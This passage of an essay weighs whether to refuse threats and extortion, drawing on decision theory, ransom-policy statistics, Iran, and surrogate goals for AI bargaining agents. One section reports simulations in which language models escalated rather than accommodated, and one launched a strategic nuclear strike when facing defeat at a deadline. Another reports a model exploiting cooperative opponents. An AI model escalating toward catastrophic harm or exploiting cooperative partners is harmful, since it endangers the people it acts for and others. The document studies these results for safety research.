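| 30% | $10.5 billion | $700 billion |

With the smaller harm, refusing is the better policy if more than a third of the blackmailers respond to it, and with the larger harm, if more than 99% do. In the paper's example, all of them respond, because the researcher predicts perfectly and acts only on his prediction.

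The single threatener on Parfit's island responds to deterrence on some days and not on others. Suppose the man he threatens has 10,000 days left to live and values a day of slavery half as much as a day of freedom. If the man always yields, the rest of his life is worth 5,000 free days. If he always refuses, he can expect about 9,500 free days when the bomber lapses once in 100,000 days on average, but only 1,000 when the bomber lapses once in 1,000 days. Refusing is the better policy as long as the lapses are, on average, more than about 17 years apart.

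This calculation explains why the man might adopt the policy, and updateless reasoning would have him stick to it on the day of the lapse. But a bomber who has forgotten what the man is like isn't responding to his disposition. It seems the man could have been disposed to ignore all threats except those made in a genuine lapse. Since each can see into the other's mind, the bomber couldn't fake a lapse, and could exploit the exception only by finding a way to make himself forget. Parfit rules out such an exception by assuming, as Gauthier had suggested, that it would have left the man less well protected. Without that assumption, the argument for refusing on the day is much weaker.

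Functional decision theory doesn't settle which threateners respond to a policy of refusing. Its formula requires a map of everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure, and *Functional Decision Theory* calls drawing such maps perhaps the largest open problem in the field. A family dealing with a kidnapper faces a practical version of this problem, since they have to judge whether he targeted them because he expected them to pay or would have targeted them anyway.

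A threat is evidence about how many threateners are undeterred. Suppose two strangers, one after the other, can threaten a target with a harm of 100 unless it gives up 10. The target thinks there is a 90% chance that only 1% of strangers are undeterred and a 10% chance that half of them are. It would then lose an average of 5.9 per stranger by refusing, compared with 10 by conceding. If the first stranger makes a threat even though he knows the target will refuse, the chance that half of all strangers are undeterred rises to about 85%, and the target would lose about 43 on average by refusing the second.

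The best plan the target could have made in advance is to refuse the first stranger and, if he threatens it anyway, pay the second. An agent that judges plans as if it were still choosing in advance should therefore refuse the first threat, even though it has learned that its policy will work poorly in future. Two accomplices could exploit this plan if the second one's gain covered the first one's loss.

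### Being right to refuse and being sure to refuse

Much of this argument is clearer if we separate three claims: that a refusal policy is worth adopting, that refusing is rational once a threat has been made, and that the target will refuse.

In 1984, Gauthier inferred directly from the value of a policy that acting on it is rational. David Lewis rejected that step in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to retaliate. He saw no inconsistency in this, because forming the intention and acting on it are different actions at different times.

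Parfit supports Lewis with an example in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But while the man is insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this too is rational, since it results from a disposition that was worth having. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, because the robber already knows that the man is insane, so burning the manuscripts protects nobody. Parfit regards such acts as unwelcome side effects of a useful disposition, and refusing a threat after deterrence has failed would be another such side effect.

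Deterrence requires the target to be someone who will refuse, and the threatener to know this. It doesn't require the refusal itself to be rational. But a target that considers refusal irrational may find it hard to become someone who will refuse. The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed why with a puzzle in which a person will receive a million dollars if, at midnight, they sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. By morning, drinking it can no longer affect the payment, so the person has no reason to drink it. Anyone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention.

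Gauthier argues that a rational person would drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. His revised test supports this, but it doesn't support refusing a threat when the person will be killed for it. Kavka thought that fully rational and moral people can't form an intention to do something they know would be senseless and terrible, even when forming it would be right. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues that they can, but agrees that carrying out the intention would be irrational.

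Even a target that forms the intention to refuse may not keep it. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the reversion problem. Once a disposition has had whatever effect it can on the other side, the best disposition is one that allows an easy way out. A threatener who foresees this change won't be deterred by the earlier disposition. MacIntosh's solution is for people to change what they care about, so that they want to keep the commitment. A man who cared more about never submitting than about staying alive would have no reason to hand over the coconut. Lewis had considered a similar move and replied that acting on such an implanted desire may satisfy it while defeating most of the person's other desires.

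Binding can make a refusal certain without making it rational. Governments that had good reasons to announce they would never negotiate have still given in when the hostages were valuable enough. But if a court has frozen a family's money, the family can't pay even if it now wants to. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour similarly criticize Gauthier's 1984 argument, which they think makes sense only if precommitment ensures that the threat will be carried out. Parfit adds that acting on a disposition isn't rational just because you can't overcome it. If the man on the island can't bring himself to part with the coconut, he may deserve less criticism, but he is still acting irrationally.

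Some writers think the right kind of agent could do without such devices. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes "costless commitment", in which an agent keeps to a policy by choice and an opponent who can predict this treats the agent as already committed. This works better when the opponent predicts more accurately. A kidnapper who can't tell how a family reasons has only the family's word that it won't pay, so most targets can't rely on costless commitment.

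*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reaches a similar result for agreements between agents that use resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan they judged best at the start. It can be rational for these agents to keep a bargain after the other side has accepted, even when they could profit by exploiting it. But according to the paper, outside incentives may still be needed in practice to get full rather than partial compliance.

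Binding can also seem pointless to an agent that would benefit from it. In a second blackmail story in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the researcher copies the agent's original code, and the agent can then modify itself so that it can never pay. An agent that considers only what its actions cause sees no benefit in this, because nothing it does now can change the copy the researcher is studying. It might even pay as much as $49 million to avoid the modification, since it expects to receive the threat anyway and paying would be $50 million cheaper than refusing. The researcher can work this out from the original code, so he releases the virus. The agent's designers could have prevented this by making it refuse from the beginning.

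## Evidence on how many threateners refusal deters

Applying the break-even formula requires data on how many extra threats a target attracts by conceding and how much more it suffers each time it refuses. The best data on both come from terrorist kidnappings of Westerners abroad, because Western governments have responded differently to the same kidnappers for decades. Researchers mostly agree that hostages fare worse when their governments refuse, but disagree about whether refusing prevents kidnappings.

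### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

The main statistical evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). Their model lets the average rate of kidnappings jump at unknown dates and estimates how the rate changes after terrorists win concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

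Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes the three groups of countries. The first is the United States and the United Kingdom, which both say they never pay. The second is ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the third is the rest of the European Union. Brandt and his co-authors estimate that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87% increase in kidnappings by refusing, but they expect terrorists to keep seizing Americans and Britons for the publicity.

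The published estimate is that a country with 100 kidnappings would have had up to 187 if it had conceded, an 87% increase. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university news release, quotes Sandler's summary of the result: "You're essentially trading one for one." Taken literally, that would be much worse than the estimate, because if a government always conceded and each concession brought another kidnapping, the kidnappings would never end.

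Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists: The costs of compliance*, studied 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries and territories between 1978 and 2005. Negotiations took place in about a third of the cases, and in about half of those the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted. For each country and year, the researchers calculated an index equal to the logarithm of one plus the total number of attacks, deaths and hostages. They estimated how this index changes with the share of attacks that led to negotiations, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

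They report that raising the negotiation rate by 1% raises the index by about 0.72%. Going from never negotiating to always negotiating adds 0.98 to the index, which is a more useful figure for the break-even formula. Because the index is a logarithm, this multiplies the underlying total by about 2.7.

The corresponding figure for successful negotiations is smaller, at 0.37%, only because successes are half as common as negotiations. Going from no successes to all successes adds 1.04 to the index, slightly more than the 0.98 for negotiations. The smaller percentage therefore doesn't support Arin and colleagues' conclusion that failed negotiations encourage terrorists even more than successful ones. Their regression that includes both rates is better evidence, because the success rate no longer has a statistically significant effect in it. If merely talking to terrorists encourages them, a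 target that negotiates but never concedes may lose some of the deterrence it hoped for.

One weakness of the study is that it has a negotiation rate only for years in which a country was attacked, which make up 603 of the 3,500 country-years. A country that deterred everybody would therefore have no rate. The average also hides large differences between countries. In monthly data, negotiations preceded more terrorism in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia.

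Simple counts of victims are less favourable to refusal. In March 1973, after Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum, President Nixon declared that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Within hours, the group murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins, who worked on hostage-taking at the research organisation RAND in the 1970s, counts 78 kidnappings of Americans in that decade, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, with one year's data missing. There were another 94 between 2000 and 2016. He sees no clear effect of the policy in these figures, but with only about eight kidnappings a year on average, even a substantial effect would be hard to detect.

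New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) compares nationalities using the think tank's database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had kidnapped since 2001. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

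### Why the studies disagree

Those totals would mean more if we knew how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could have seized. If there were ten times as many Americans as French citizens in the dangerous areas, 225 American hostages against 143 French ones would suggest that refusal deters very well. If there were as many French citizens as Americans, it would suggest the opposite. Jenkins says that Americans top the list partly because they are present almost everywhere.

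The same problem affects the estimates that favour refusal. Some of the Europeans kidnapped after 2001 were in former French North Africa, where al-Qaeda's kidnappers could reach Europeans more easily than Americans or Britons. Kidnappings of Europeans might therefore have risen even if no government had paid.

Kidnappers also may not know who they are taking. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton, of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which concluded that nationality affects what happens to hostages but doesn't seem to affect who is taken. Jihadists often seized whoever they could reach, and criminal gangs sometimes sold their captives to terrorist groups.

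This could help to reconcile the studies. Suppose a gang that can't tell nationalities apart would seize 100 Westerners a year if nobody paid, 20 of them American. If European ransoms encourage it to seize 180, about 36 will be American. Americans make up 20% of the victims in both cases, so someone comparing victims by nationality would conclude that ransom policy makes no difference, even though ransoms have raised the total by 80%. The United States would then suffer the harm from its refusals but get very little deterrence from them, like the small firm that stops paying while its neighbours continue.

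That explanation must be incomplete if the United States and the United Kingdom really avoided an 87% increase, because kidnappers would have had to treat their citizens differently. Arin and colleagues also tested whether negotiations elsewhere affected terrorism in a given country. The estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Another difficulty is that no government in these studies has followed a strict never-concede policy. Jenkins reports how often the captors of different nationalities won concessions, from anyone, in the data that Brandt and colleagues used:

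| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages more often than for hostages from the ten countries that reportedly pay. After 2001, they won concessions in about one in ten American cases and one in four cases from those countries, a difference of only about 13 percentage points. We can't learn much from this comparison about a target that never concedes, which might deter more kidnappers than either.

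Kidnappers had good reason to think that taking Americans might bring them concessions or money. The Reagan administration secretly sold arms, and other governments also made concessions for American hostages. When hijackers held an American airliner's passengers in Lebanon in 1985 and demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners, Israel freed some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages were out, though it denied any connection. The American government also didn't stop families and companies from paying ransoms, so a kidnapper who wanted cash had no reason to care that the government itself would refuse.

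Jenkins gives a rough idea of how common such kidnappers are. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, and most of them seem to have been criminals seeking cash. Remote tribal groups or individuals, who are unlikely to have understood American policy, carried out another 18. Together these make up 38% of the total. The count leaves out everyone who considered kidnapping an American and decided against it, so 38% isn't the share of potential kidnappers who are undeterred.

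### Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina

The first wave of diplomatic kidnappings, in South America, is a useful comparison because neighbouring governments responded very differently. Brazil's government conceded to the guerrillas. It released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, seized in September 1969; 40 for the German ambassador, seized in June 1970; and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, seized that December. Each success seems to have encouraged another attempt and a larger demand.

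Uruguay's government refused to negotiate over an American adviser in 1970, and the Tupamaro guerrillas killed him. Kidnappings continued there, many of them for publicity and with no demand. Argentina's government also refused to negotiate, so guerrillas turned to companies, and the ransoms grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappers there took one Coca-Cola executive and soon took two more.

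By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the often brutal suppression of the guerrilla groups, and thinks that the fate of kidnappers matters more than policy on concessions. He makes the same point about ordinary kidnappings in the United States, where families routinely pay, often with the FBI's help, but the police usually catch the kidnappers. The evidence from Brazil and Argentina that conceding encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence from Uruguay that refusing prevents it.

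### What happens to the hostages

The second quantity is easier to measure, because hostages who die or come home leave records. New America counts 90 Western hostages whose captors murdered them between 2001 and 2016:

| Nationality | Hostages | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Other outcomes show a similar gap. About 43% of American hostages had died, were still captive or remained unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. Excluding cases with unknown outcomes, the shares are 28% and 12%. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages and none of its four American hostages, three of whom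 it murdered.

Part of this difference probably reflects captors' hostility toward the United States and the United Kingdom rather than ransom policy. Jenkins points out that revenge on the United States was one of the jihadists' main aims during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the United Kingdom fought in both. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other captors killed 6%. But those other captors often wanted money, and private parties often paid it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hostility from the effect of payment.

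France provides a better test because jihadists have similar complaints about it but release many more of its citizens. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue a French aid worker, President Sarkozy's government resolved to pay less and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 came after that raid. This is some evidence that the policy itself endangers hostages, though ISIS also rose in those later years, and some of the deaths resulted from rescue attempts or reprisals for them.

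Refusing to pay a ransom is dangerous even when captors don't kill hostages over it, partly because of rescue attempts. Of the attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists, 20% ended in the hostage's death. An American raid in Yemen in 2014 led to the death of Pierre Korkie, a South African whose captors were due to release him within hours, after receiving $200,000.

### Counting lives on both sides

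These figures allow a rough break-even calculation that counts only hostages' deaths as losses. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 47% of American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. If ransom policy explains the entire difference, the expected number of deaths per kidnapping is 0.47 under refusal and 0.12 under concession, so the break-even share is 0.12 / 0.47, or about 26%.

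The next table starts from 100 kidnappings of a refusing country's citizens, 47 of which end in murder. For each estimate, it shows how many kidnappings the country would suffer if it conceded. The undeterred share in the third column is the 100 kidnappings that happen despite refusal, divided by that number.

| Estimate | Kidnappings if it concedes | Implied undeterred share | Hostages murdered if it concedes |
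|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues, 1978–2013 | 126–157 | 64–79% | 15–19 |
| Brandt and colleagues, 2001–2013 | 164–187 | 53–61% | 20–22 |
| Arin and colleagues | about 270 | about 37% | about 32 |
| Needed to break even | about 390 | about 26% | 47 |

Refusing leads to more hostage deaths than conceding on every estimate, because kidnappings would have to almost quadruple before conceding led to as many deaths. New America's wider sample gives a similar threshold, since the murder rate for Americans and Britons together was 15%, about 3.6 times the rate for other Westerners.

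The row for Arin and colleagues is the least reliable. Their total combines attacks, deaths and hostages. Also, very few countries always negotiate or never negotiate, so multiplying by 2.7 extends their result well beyond most of the cases they studied. The other rows assume that conceding every time would raise kidnappings by no more than the concessions in the data did, but the true increase could be larger.

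The conclusion also depends on how many American hostages would survive if their government paid. If conceding would raise kidnappings by 87%, refusing saves lives overall as long as captors would still murder more than about 25% of American hostages once the government started conceding. That is about twice the rate for other Westerners, and hatred of the United States might be enough to explain the difference.

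Ransoms also pay for weapons. With an 87% increase, conceding would save about 25 of the original 47 hostages but would require paying 187 ransoms. If more than about one ransom in eight led to a death elsewhere, refusing would save more lives than conceding. Ransoms were a minor source of income for ISIS, according to New America, but Jenkins calls them a principal source for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen. He also notes that the Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's guerrillas could raise more than that from one kidnapping.

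Nobody has measured how many deaths a typical ransom pays for, and even the sums paid are mostly secret, so this part of c remains a guess. The calculation also leaves out any prisoners a government releases and the months that the additional hostages spend in captivity. A government might reasonably refuse for these reasons, but on the available evidence it couldn't justify refusal just by saying that deterrence saves hostages' lives.

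### Disputes with political adversaries

Steinberg (2015), in *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question*, reaches a stronger conclusion from theory alone. In his model, strictly refusing to negotiate never lowers the government's costs compared with keeping negotiation available. The model is a sequence of moves between a government and a group that wants political change and may turn to terrorism. The government's costs build up faster than the group's, and democratic governments are more likely to want to end the conflict early.

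The result depends on the kind of opponent. Steinberg assumes that terrorists start out seeking political change, so they have a grievance before they make any threat and may pursue it even if the government refuses to negotiate. A gang that takes hostages only for ransom has no such grievance, and in Lapan and Sandler's model a credible pledge could keep it from attacking. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and neither can be used to estimate which kind of opponent is more common.

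Many supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) think it recommends refusing all threats. *Iran and FDT*, an essay written in 2026 during Iran's war with the United States, calls Iran the closest real example of a state that follows this advice. It argues that decades of sanctions and bombing have ruined the country's economy and driven away many of its richest and most capable citizens.

The essay offers three explanations for why refusal hasn't protected Iran. First, American administrations change every four or eight years, and a new one may persuade itself that Iran will give in this time, so Iran has to prove its resolve again. Second, domestic politics constrains Iran's leaders, who could lose power if they appeared to submit to the United States. Outsiders who see this as irrational may try to change the government instead of leaving it alone. Third, Iran's opponents have real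 interests in its nuclear programme and its armed allies, so both sides might gain more from a compromise than from holding firm.

The third explanation makes Iran a weaker test. If an opponent would bomb a nuclear site to destroy it, whether or not Iran might give in, the opponent is issuing a warning, which a refusal policy can't deter. Iran also hasn't refused every demand, since in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. That history might make Iran look less resolute to a new administration, but it also gives Iran a reason to doubt that conceding would end the pressure.

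We also can't observe what would have happened if Iran had conceded. The essay supposes that an Iran that hired lobbyists and seemed harmless while it grew stronger would be decades ahead. That may be right, but we can't infer what share of Iran's opponents refusal deterred from a single country that differs from its neighbours in so many other ways. A comment on the essay objects more narrowly that functional decision theory recommends refusing only when the threatener can simulate the target well enough for the result to affect his behaviour.

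### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers could run controlled tests with artificial agents by repeating the same dispute many times and changing one thing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

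On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a move, which didn't have to match. Its 30 options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more violent one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when close to defeat. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. Some threats brought compliance, so the models weren't following a policy of never conceding. But when both sides answered threats by escalating, they resembled the two drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels, except that the models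 could still have backed down.

The design of Payne's tournament may explain much of this. Neither side could prove before the game that it would never concede, and because they moved simultaneously, neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. Every game also ended with a winner, so a model that held back might lose. The tournament can't be used to estimate the undeterred share, because it doesn't compare how often a model threatens an opponent it knows will refuse with how often it threatens one it knows will concede.

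It does show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the scenario. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only 33% when there was one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75% with a deadline. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. A target that had used the open-ended games to estimate how likely this model was to carry out a threat would have badly underestimated the danger.

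Payne also describes earlier experiments that bear on whether models distinguish between opponents. In a 2025 study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed it. Such a model might leave a known refuser alone. But in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, which Lamparth and colleagues studied in 2024, models failed to distinguish meaningfully between opponents with different characteristics. A refusal policy would not deter a threatener that treats refusers like any other target.

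Nothing real was at stake in any of these games, so they can't show how an agent would act with its owner's money, or how often people would instruct agents to make threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses smaller disputes that are closer to ordinary extortion. In one scenario, a businessman wants a city contract from a mayor and could hire a private investigator to find something damaging. The cost of the investigator is left blank, so researchers can vary how much the businessman loses by carrying out his threat. If they also varied what he knew about the mayor's past refusals, they could measure how many threats a reputation for refusing prevents.

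## Policies that sometimes concede or limit the damage

A 63% chance of refusal is enough to deter Alice if she is sure to press her button, so Bob could pay in roughly a third of cases and still give her no reason to threaten him. If she threatened him anyway, by mistake or in a rage, he would have some chance of losing $1,000 instead of $10,000.

### Accepting a bad offer some of the time

The idea comes from a solution that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts any offer above zero will receive very low ones. If she rejects everything below $5, a proposer who knows this will offer $5. But she gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4 because he thinks it fair, or because he has already committed to offering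 no more.

Yudkowsky's responder accepts $4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer would keep $6, so he can expect slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an even split. The worse the offer, the less often she accepts:

| Offer | Accepts slightly less than | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
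| $1 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

She has to stay slightly below these limits, because at exactly five in six the proposer would do equally well offering $4 or $5. Like rejecting every unfair offer, this policy keeps the incentive to be fair, but it also gets her something from people who are unfair anyway.

Some advocates of refusing threats have extended this method to other games, including Chicken. In the version described earlier, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 in a crash. Suppose both drivers consider it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average gain of 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the method has the other swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. The other driver loses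 3.97 on average, compared with 100 if he never swerves.

The 97% figure depends on what the opponent would have got without the commitment. If both drivers would otherwise have swerved and got 0, an opponent who can expect 1.85 from committing has good reason to do it. To discourage him, the driver has to swerve less than about 95% of the time, which raises the driver's average loss to about 5.7.

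### How often a target can afford to concede

A small chance of refusal is enough in Chicken because the crash hurts the opponent as much as the driver. Most threateners lose far less than their targets do when they carry out a threat. The limit on conceding follows from the payoffs of the basic game by simple arithmetic, and is not a published result. With gain g, setup cost s, execution cost k and refusal probability r as before, a threatener who always carries out a refused threat expects to lose by threatening when

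1 − r < (s + k) / (g + k).

The left-hand side is the probability that the target concedes. With Alice's figures, the limit is 550 / 1,500, or about 37%.

Suppose that a concession is worth 10 to the threatener, the threat costs nothing to set up, the demand is 10 and the harm is 100. If carrying out the threat costs him 10, the target can concede almost half the time. An undeterred threatener whom a concession would satisfy then costs it about 55 on average instead of 100, and calculating threateners still stay away. The break-even share rises from 10% to about 18%. The result changes a great deal with the threatener's costs:

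| Threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | Limit on conceding | Target's average loss to an undeterred threatener | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 85 | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 55 | 18% |
| 90 | 90% | 19 | 53% |

The target can avoid the harm nine times out of ten only if the threatener would lose nine times as much by carrying out the threat as he would gain from a concession. Two drivers heading for a crash meet that condition, but an attacker who only has to withhold a decryption key doesn't. If he has also automated the whole attack, so that both s and k are zero, the limit is zero, and any chance of a concession gives him an expected profit.

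Conceding at random also does little when the harm is far larger than the demand. If the harm in the example were 10,000, someone who conceded half the time would still lose about 5,005 on average to each undeterred threatener, and the break-even share would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

If the threatener might withdraw after a refusal, e × k replaces k in the formula, which lowers the limit. If Alice would press the button only one time in ten, the limit is about 9.5%.

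One advantage of the method is that the target can treat all committed threateners the same way, whether they were always unable to back down or made themselves so to win concessions. This works as long as the target concedes rarely enough that threateners don't gain by committing themselves for that purpose.

### What could go wrong with conceding at random

Choosing that rate requires some knowledge of what threateners stand to gain and lose. Suppose that a target has 100 potential threateners. Ten are undeterred. Of the other 90, half would lose 10 by carrying out a refused threat and half would lose 2. All of them would gain 10 from a concession, and all carry out refused threats. With a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, the target's expected losses are:

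| Policy | Threats received | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never concede | 10 | 1,000 |
| Concede 16% of the time | 10 | 856 |
| Concede 49% of the time | 55 | about 3,075 |
| Always concede | 100 | 1,000 |

Conceding 16% of the time is better than either simple policy. But a target that thought all its threateners had the higher cost might choose 49%, which would attract 45 extra threats, about half of which would end in the threatened harm. Conceding slightly too often is much worse than slightly too rarely. Advocates of the method accept that a target that knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs should simply refuse.

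Threateners must also believe that the target will abide by the draw. Once a threat has arrived, a target facing a harm of 100 would rather give up 10, so it is tempted to draw again if the first draw requires it to refuse. Outsiders would find this cheating hard to detect, because even a target that honestly pays half the time has a one in eight chance of paying three times in a row. A claim never to pay is easier to check, since a single payment disproves it. The target could let a trustee hold the money and draw the lots in public. A government that did this would have to tell some hostages' families that they had lost a lottery, which may be harder to defend than a rule that applies to everyone.

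Two sides dividing something may also disagree about what is fair. In Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems, one might think an equal split of 100 units is fair while the other claims 67 for itself. If fighting leaves both with nothing, the first can accept that claim slightly less than 75% of the time. The second then expects slightly less than the 50 units it would get from an equal split, and the two still usually reach agreement instead of fighting. Responding to an ordinary threat requires no standard of fair division, since the threatener should do no better than if he had made no threat. But the parties may still disagree about what would have happened without the threat.

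Repeated offers are harder to deal with. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game judges each offer separately, and the proposer can make a new offer after each rejection. He can offer $1, then $2, and so on up to $5, and expect to keep about $8.33. If she refuses any more unfair offers after the first rejection, he can still open with $1, follow it with $5, and expect about $7.22. To remove his incentive to open with an unfair offer, she would have to turn down even a fair second offer, and she would miss good deals when he had honestly misjudged what was fair or had learned something new.

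Alice could use the same trick. If Bob pays 36% of the time and makes a new random draw for each threat, she can withdraw after each refusal and threaten him again. Each attempt costs her $50 and has a 36% chance of winning her $1,000. To prevent this, Bob has to make one draw for Alice and apply the result to all her later threats. He also has to recognise when an accomplice is acting for her.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

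A target can also try to change what threateners threaten to do, without changing how it responds. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) imagines someone who fears death threats and makes herself care just as strongly about something meaningless, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. An extorter who knows this can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies. Baumann calls the added concern a *surrogate goal*. He doubts that people can easily change what they care about in this way and considers the idea more realistic for artificial agents.

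*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives a more everyday example. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn her money instead.

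Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $1,000, the advertisements would cost him $5,000, and his agent gives in to 60% of such threats. If Alice threatens to run the advertisements and always carries out refused threats, Bob loses $2,600 on average. If she instead threatens to burn the money, he loses $600 on average. She loses nothing by switching, because she wins the concession equally often with either threat and spends $100 when it fails.

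Alice doesn't gain anything by switching to a harmless threat either, so the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests a small inducement in a 2026 research agenda. Bob's agent could respond to a threat to burn $95 exactly as it would respond to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Alice would then save $5 whenever the threat failed. The group calls such a policy *concession-equivalent*, because the target is as likely to concede to the harmless threat as to the corresponding harmful one.

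A surrogate goal does not prevent extortion, and Bob still leaves the market 60% of the time. Baumann points out that targets can combine a surrogate goal with other defences, including a refusal policy. If a target never concedes and a fraction t of its undeterred threateners threaten the surrogate, it suffers the harm only from the rest, and the break-even share becomes c / ((1 − t) × e × h). With a demand of 10, a harm of 100 and certain execution, the break-even share rises from 10% to 20% if half of these threateners target the surrogate, and to 100% if nine in ten do.

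Unfortunately, many undeterred threateners would have no reason to switch:

| Undeterred threatener | Would a surrogate goal deflect the threat? |
|---|---|
| Wants revenge | No, because the surrogate harm doesn't hurt the target |
| Wants publicity | Only if the harmless threat attracts as much attention |
| Thinks the target is bluffing about refusing | Yes, if he knows about the surrogate goal and believes in it |
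| Knows nothing about the target's policy | Probably not, since he is unlikely to know about the surrogate goal |
| Bound himself or built an automatic device beforehand | Only if he chose the surrogate harm at that time |

### How a surrogate goal can fail

If Alice hasn't heard of Bob's surrogate goal, she threatens to run the advertisements. As long as Bob's agent treats both threats alike, he loses $2,600 on average, the same as without the surrogate goal. Bob could try to steer Alice toward threatening to burn money instead by making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if the agent gives in to only 40% of them and Alice doesn't know she could threaten to burn money, Bob's average loss rises to $3,400. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* mentions this danger and tests only agents that treat both threats alike.

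Alice may also know about the surrogate goal and take it for a trick. She has some reason to suspect this, because Bob himself doesn't care whether she burns her money and would be better off if his agent ignored the threat. Baumann argues that her disbelief leaves the target no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal, since the target still cares about the original harm and responds to it as usual. A target that only pretended to have a surrogate goal could ignore threats against that goal, but a threatener who saw through the pretence would go back to threatening the original harm.

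Someone who has really adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it. If she now cares intensely about platinum spheres, saying so may invite threats involving them. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. If the target is an artificial agent, the threatener might be able to check whether the goal is real by simulating the agent, or the designers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

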